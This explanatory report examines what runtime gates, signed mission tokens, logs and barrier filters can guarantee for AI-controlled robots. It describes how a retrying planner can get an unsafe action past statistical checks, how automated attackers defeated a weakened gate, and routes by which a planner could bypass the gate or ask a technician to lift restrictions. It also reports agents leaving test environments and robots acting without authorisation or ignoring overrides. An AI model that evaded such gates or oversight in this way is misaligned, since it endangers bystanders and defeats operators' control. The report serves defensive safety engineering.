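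## What these mechanisms can be shown to guarantee

Developers can offer a regulator two kinds of evidence that a machine is safe, mathematical proofs and tests. A proof derives a claim from stated assumptions and holds wherever those assumptions are true. A test shows what the machine did in the cases tested. Custody and containment systems for AI agents have some of both, so their value depends on how closely the assumptions and test cases match a real machine.

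### Four claims and their trusted bases

A guarantee's trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for it to hold. The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often each assumption fails in daily use.

| Guarantee | Claim | Trusted base | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission token | The controller receives only actions that a validly signed mission allows | Mission compiler, keys, gate, nonce register, clock, state estimate | The robot knows which room it is in and which object it is holding |
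| Dispatch check | Each released motion is the approved one, and permission for it is still in force | Motion generator, physical checker, gateway, sensors, clock | Nothing else can send commands to the actuators |
| Anchored log | Nobody can alter or delete an anchored entry without leaving a mismatch | Hash function, recorder, outside holder of the root | Every action passed through the recorder |
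| Barrier filter | A machine that starts in the safe set stays there | Distance sensors, model of the machine's motion, brakes | The measured distance is correct |

The trusted bases are larger than the short claims suggest. Chepuri and Srivastava list nine trusted components for AuthGuard-R, including the program that estimates the robot's state. On a robot that navigates by camera, that program may contain a neural network, in which case the trusted base includes a learned component even though the design is meant to avoid trusting a learned planner. Their proofs also do not cover stolen signing keys, dishonest operators or attacks below the level of the state estimate, such as tampering with a sensor.

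Terms in a proof can also be narrower than they sound. In Heydari Shahna and colleagues' work on the excavator, a "certificate" means only that a motion passed the physical checks at the sampled points. When the bucket was loaded, the program checked the mechanism at seven points and the oil flow at 41. The dispatch proof shows that the excavator receives the motion that passed these checks, but not that the motion is safe between those points.

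Combining the four guarantees does not remove their individual limits either. The token and the barrier filter both need an accurate position, which neither the dispatch check nor the log provides.

### Errors that stronger cryptography does not reduce

Cryptographers call a probability negligible if, for every polynomial *p*, it falls below 1/*p*(κ) once the security parameter κ, which determines the length of the keys, is large enough. In practice, these probabilities are tiny. A 128-bit authentication code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of guessing correctly.

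Chepuri and Srivastava apply the term only to forged signatures, hash collisions and approvals without the required keys. They state that perception and localisation errors, model hallucinations and software bugs have to be measured separately. For example, a delivery robot that makes 200 deliveries a day and confuses two rooms once in 1,000 deliveries would go to the wrong room about every five days, each time with a valid signature, regardless of key length.

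The tests have to suit the type of error. To test perception, engineers can compare the robot's estimated position with a surveyed one over many trips through the actual building. For software, they may be able to prove that a small gate is correct, but it is much harder to extend the proof to the map, the clock and the sensor drivers.

Specification errors are difficult to count because a test needs a definition of the right outcome. If that definition comes from the signed mission and the operator signed for the wrong station, the test will count a delivery to that station as a success. To catch the error, someone would have to ask the ward whether the medicine arrived where it was needed.

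Errors also pass from one stage to the next. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. A verifier can then reason correctly and still approve a path through the pedestrian. They also warn that a threshold tuned by testing remains an empirical result, even if a formally verified monitor uses it. Their paper is a research agenda, so they argue these points without testing a complete system.

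### Replacing the planner without repeating the safety case

A safety case is the structured argument that a machine is acceptably safe. Developers update AI models too often to repeat the whole argument each time, so they would like it to depend on the gate alone. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is justified.

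In Wan and colleagues' model, the gate calculates a set of acceptable actions before each decision. If the planner's proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, a fallback takes over. An action is viable if it keeps the machine within its safety limits and leaves the fallback able to work. They assume the worst possible planner, one that has access to the true state of the world, the errors in the sensor readings and the contents of the set.

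The paper proves that the highest chance of such a planner getting a nonviable action executed equals the chance that the set contains at least one. The machine executes only proposals from the set, so if the set has no nonviable actions, the planner can't choose a harmful one. If the set contains even one, the worst-case planner will find it. A bound that holds for every planner therefore requires control over the whole set, a property the paper calls setwise soundness.

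A common way of certifying gates lacks this property. The gate applies a statistical test to each proposed action and has at most, say, a 5% chance of accepting a nonviable one. In a warehouse version of the paper's example, every aisle ahead of a robot is blocked, and the gate has one noisy reading for each aisle. If the planner proposes a single aisle, the chance of a wrong approval is 5%. If it proposes ten aisles in turn and takes the first that the gate approves, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 aisles, it is about 92%.

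This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile, since many planners retry after a refusal or choose the best of several proposals. The figures hold only if the errors in the readings are independent. If the same error affected every reading, retrying would not increase the risk. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the probabilities add up, so ten attempts give 50%. The problem affects statistical tests, but not a rule that compares a destination with a signed list, which gives the same answer however many times the planner retries.

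The remedy is to estimate a region that contains the machine's true state with high probability, and to admit only actions that are viable everywhere in that region. The probability must apply to the whole region rather than just to each measurement. If engineers combine thirteen independent measurements, each with a 95% interval, the chance that all thirteen intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

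For a complete run, Wan and colleagues derive the bound

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated region, *ε*ₜ is the chance that the gate wrongly admits an action at step *t*, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. The *ε*ₜ terms are summed over all steps, so even one error in a million checks gives a total of 0.288 over the 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, and the bound would allow a violation in more than a quarter of shifts. If the gate instead uses a fixed, deterministic calculation, every *ε*ₜ is zero and only Γ and η remain.

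The bound stays the same if developers replace the planner, even in the middle of a run, provided that they leave the region estimate, the admission calculation and the fallback unchanged. A poor planner makes the machine use its fallback more often, but it does not raise the bound. However, the result depends on several further conditions:

- The planner has no other way to reach the actuators.
- Nothing the planner reports can weaken the test. A gate may use its suggestions to shrink the set, but a rule that skips the check when the planner is highly confident would let a bad planner through.
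- The estimate of the region is reliable whatever the planner does. Calibration on the runs of one particular planner does not ensure this.

The last condition rules out most failure detectors for VLA models, because their thresholds are set using one model's successful runs. The second is a problem for KNOWS, the filter that uses the VLA model's own attention to identify the robot's target. A new model may direct its attention differently, so the filter's safety argument would have to be checked again after a replacement. Zheng and colleagues propose more generally that developers who replace a model re-establish only the claims that depended on it. Those claims may concern only how well the robot works if the model is a planner outside the gate, but they include the robot's safety if the model detects people.

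The paper by Wan and colleagues is a draft that contains proofs and no experiments. It does not explain how to calculate the viable actions of a real robot, which may be the hardest part. It also covers only one gate on one path to the actuators. A mobile robot with separate gates for its wheels and its arm would need a new calculation, because moving one can make it unsafe to move the other.

### Situations that the sensors cannot distinguish

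Even an ideal gate can use only what the sensors tell it. Suppose a pallet may or may not be hiding a person. Driving forward is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that every gate faces the limit

*ᾱ* + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here *ᾱ* is the risk that the gate accepts an unsafe action when the person is there, and β is the chance that it refuses to let the robot drive forward when nobody is there. δ measures how well the available readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always).

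The gate's decision depends only on its readings and perhaps on chance, so its probability of allowing the movement can differ by at most δ between harmless and dangerous cases. If δ is 0 and the gate allows the robot forward in 90% of harmless cases, it also does so in at least 90% of dangerous ones. If δ is 0.3, the figure is still at least 60%. For the gate to allow the movement in 90% of harmless cases but only 1% of dangerous ones, δ must be at least 0.89.

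More sensor readings help only if they contain some information about the difference between the two situations. For sensors with simple random errors, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of readings, so taking four times as many readings doubles the limit. If the two situations look the same from every angle the robot can try, δ remains 0 however long the robot waits.

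Designers can still avoid the dilemma by fencing people out of the area, choosing an action that is safe either way, such as moving forward slowly enough to stop, or handing control to the fallback. The familiar guarantees for Simplex systems and barrier filters avoid it by assuming exact knowledge of the machine's state. Wan and colleagues treat both as special cases of their own result.

### Checks that fail together

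A second check adds less protection when both checks can fail from the same cause. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous situations and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of them. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a dirty camera that supplies both. This cause alone makes both checks miss 0.1% of dangerous situations. Their other misses coincide by chance in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, almost eleven times the figure for independent checks.

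Better software behind the camera would barely improve this. Even if engineers eliminated all the other misses, the shared 0.1% would remain, and adding a third check that used the same camera wouldn't reduce it.

Such shared causes are common in robots. In AuthGuard-R, the authorisation gate and the safety gate both use the estimated state. If that estimate wrongly places the robot in a public corridor, both gates may approve a movement through a private office. Sensors with separate electronics can also fail together. For example, a stack of pallets can block the view of both a laser scanner and a camera.

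The training of learned models introduces another shared cause of failure. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems that use a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. They warn that parts of such a system can fail together when they share data or internal representations. For example, a world model that has lost track of an obstacle behind a pallet may predict a clear path for the planner and then score that path as safe. Wang and colleagues therefore consider an evaluation by a world model useful only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test.

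To measure the combined miss rate, engineers have to run both checks on the same dangerous situations and count the ones that both miss. They can't multiply the checks' separate miss rates, because that assumes the checks miss situations independently, which is what the engineers want to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 representative situations with no joint misses.

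### What 504 blocked attacks show

The excavator study included 504 attacks that could have succeeded, and the full method blocked them all. If the method fails with probability *p* in each attack, the chance that it blocks all 504 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.59%. The failure rate is therefore at most about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. When every attack is blocked, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of attacks.

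The calculation is valid only if the attacks are drawn independently and at random from those the machine will meet in use. Heydari Shahna and colleagues instead defined 21 families of attacks and used 24 variants of each. For each of the weaker gates they report, the number of successful attacks is a multiple of 24, which suggests that a gate usually blocks a whole family or none of it. If so, the evidence is closer to 21 independent results than to 504, and the limit rises to about 13%. Even this figure assumes that the families are a random sample of real attacks, and nobody knows how representative they are.

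A fixed failure rate is even less informative when the attacker can adapt. With only the check on a permission's scope removed, 24 of the 504 attacks (4.8%) succeeded. The study's automated attackers defeated that same gate in all 16 campaigns of 64 attempts each. Repetition alone would explain much of this, because 64 independent attempts with a 4.8% chance of success will succeed at least once about 96% of the time. But an attacker can also learn from refusals. If a gate mishandles one destination out of 10,000, random tests will rarely reveal the flaw, but an attacker who knows about it can succeed every time.

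The same calculation applies to wrongful refusals. The full method accepted all 120 legitimate requests, which is consistent with a refusal rate of up to 2.5%, but only if the requests are representative. For a machine with 200 jobs a day, a 2.5% rate would mean five unnecessary refusals daily.

### Failure rates that safety standards require

Engineers rate conventional safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849 defines performance levels (PL) for the safety-related parts of machine controls, and IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity levels (SIL). The table compares the two sets of levels for functions in continuous or frequent use. The last column shows how long a function would have to run without a dangerous failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the upper end of each range.

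| ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours of testing without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| PL b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| PL c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, for failure rates below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which has no equivalent in ISO 13849.

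A single robot would need 342 years of continuous operation to reach the three million hours for PL d. A fleet of 1,000 could reach them in 125 days, but only if the hours were representative. An hour in an empty warehouse provides almost no evidence about a system that detects people.

Manufacturers of conventional safety devices calculate the failure rate of a whole safety function instead of measuring it by testing the finished machine. They know how often each part fails from large numbers of relays and circuits, and they account for redundancy, self-tests and failures with a common cause. Software does not wear out, so this kind of failure rate does not describe its faults. For software, the standards instead require a controlled development process, from precise requirements to verification.

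A neural network that detects people fits neither approach. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera. The network's errors depend on the scene, so it may consistently miss a person in an unusual posture. Retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the update, so developers can't assume the earlier evidence still holds.

The usual measures of accuracy are also hard to convert into dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a detector analyses ten images a second and misses a visible person in one image out of 1,000. It makes 36 such errors for every hour that someone is in view. Most of these are probably harmless because the next image corrects them, but a long run of misses could be fatal. The accuracy per image doesn't show how often such runs occur.

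For these reasons, learned components rarely earn such ratings. Designers usually leave the AI planner unrated and assign the safety function to a conventional scanner, controller and brake. That equipment's rating covers only the function as specified. If the designer made the scanner's protective zone too short, the robot can stop too late even when the equipment works perfectly.

### EmbodiedGovBench

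*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a robot obeys the rules while carrying out its task, whereas most robot benchmarks measure whether it completes the task. In one example, a kitchen robot can't find a mug, and one of its options is to open a cabinet, which requires a supervisor's approval. If the robot opens it without asking, the benchmark counts the action as unauthorised, even if the robot completes the task.

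The benchmark's GovScore is the average of four scores, each from 0 to 1. The first measures whether the robot uses only permitted skills. The others measure its recovery from faults, its response to changes in a skill's version or permissions, and its accountability, which includes obeying human overrides and keeping records.

Qin and colleagues tested four systems in 125 simulated household scenarios. In about a fifth of these, no action could satisfy every rule, so a perfect score was impossible.

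| System | Tasks completed | Permitted skills | Recovery | Changed skills | Accountability | GovScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that aims only at task success | 89.6% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Planner that writes program code | 88.0% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Planner that estimates which skills will work | 89.6% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Planner with a governance layer | 69.6% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

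The first three systems completed almost the same share of tasks but differed in how well they obeyed the rules, a difference that would not show up in a benchmark that measures only task success. The planner with the governance layer completed a smaller share. Obedience may explain part of this gap, because some scenarios included a human order to stop, and a robot that follows it may leave its task unfinished.

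The recovery score hardly distinguishes the systems, since even the planner that only retries after a fault scores almost 1. Qin and colleagues conclude that their scenarios did not put enough stress on recovery. The "override integrity" score is misleading because two systems received full marks even though they detected none of the human overrides. The average also hides differences that matter to an operator, since excellent records could offset poor obedience. Zheng and colleagues object for a similar reason to combining proofs, test results and field observations in one confidence score.

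The governed system had an advantage because Qin and colleagues wrote both the rules and the correct answers. They also tested their own simplified imitations of two published planners instead of the originals. The most important limitation, which they acknowledge, is that nobody has shown that a high GovScore predicts fewer incidents in real use. The score measures compliance in simulated tests, so it is weak evidence of how often a robot would injure someone.

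### A planner that looks for another route

Wan and colleagues put a lower bound on the risk from a path that bypasses the gate. If the planner can reach the actuators directly with probability *p*, the chance of a violation is at least *p* times the rate at which it then chooses harmful actions. If *p* is 1% and the planner always acts harmfully when it bypasses the gate, the risk is at least 1%, even with a perfect gate.

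Designers can no longer justify the no-bypass assumption, as they often do, by arguing that the planner has no reason to look for another route. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that software agents had left their test environments and broken into outside systems.

A robot's motor controller may be easier to isolate than a computer on a large network, especially if it accepts only commands with the gate's authentication code. Engineers should still test the isolation. They can use the planner's own computer to try to reach the motor controller, the maintenance port, the gate's keys and the update service, and repeat the tests whenever they change the software or the network.

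Some routes do not involve the robot's own actuators. A planner could ask a technician to lift a restriction, or send a misleading request to another robot. The technician or the second robot would then carry out the action, so a gate on the first robot's motors would have nothing to check.

### Less risk or false confidence

A partial guarantee can still remove a whole class of failures. If the token check works, a printed sign alone cannot change a robot's destination. An attacker must get an authorised person's approval, steal a key or exploit a flaw in the trusted base. These are harder to do than printing a sign, and the operator can concentrate on preventing them.

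Zheng and colleagues add that developers can use a powerful model without first verifying everything it might do, as long as other components limit its authority. Full verification of general-purpose models is still far off, so waiting for it would leave robots already in use with less protection. A limited guarantee can also help after an accident. If the log shows that the gate released the approved motion, investigators can look first at the sensors, the mission and the machine.

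The case against partial guarantees is that people may respond to them by taking more risks. Suppose a filter halves the rate of collisions for each hour that people and robots work close together. If the operator then removes a fence and those hours triple, the number of collisions rises by half, even though the filter works as promised.

People may also think a guarantee covers more than it does. A manager who reads that each movement is "cryptographically authorised" may assume that someone has checked it for safety, and a score of 0.94 can look like a 94% chance that nothing will go wrong. Staff who trust the gate may read missions less carefully before signing them. If so, the gate would give better protection against planted instructions, but more of the signed missions would contain errors.

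On balance, the case for partial guarantees is stronger, provided that operators add them to existing protection rather than replace it. A token check is a good reason to worry less about printed signs, but it is no evidence that the robot will detect a person. An operator who wants to take down the fence needs that evidence from on-site tests of the sensors and brakes, with people moving as they do during a normal shift.
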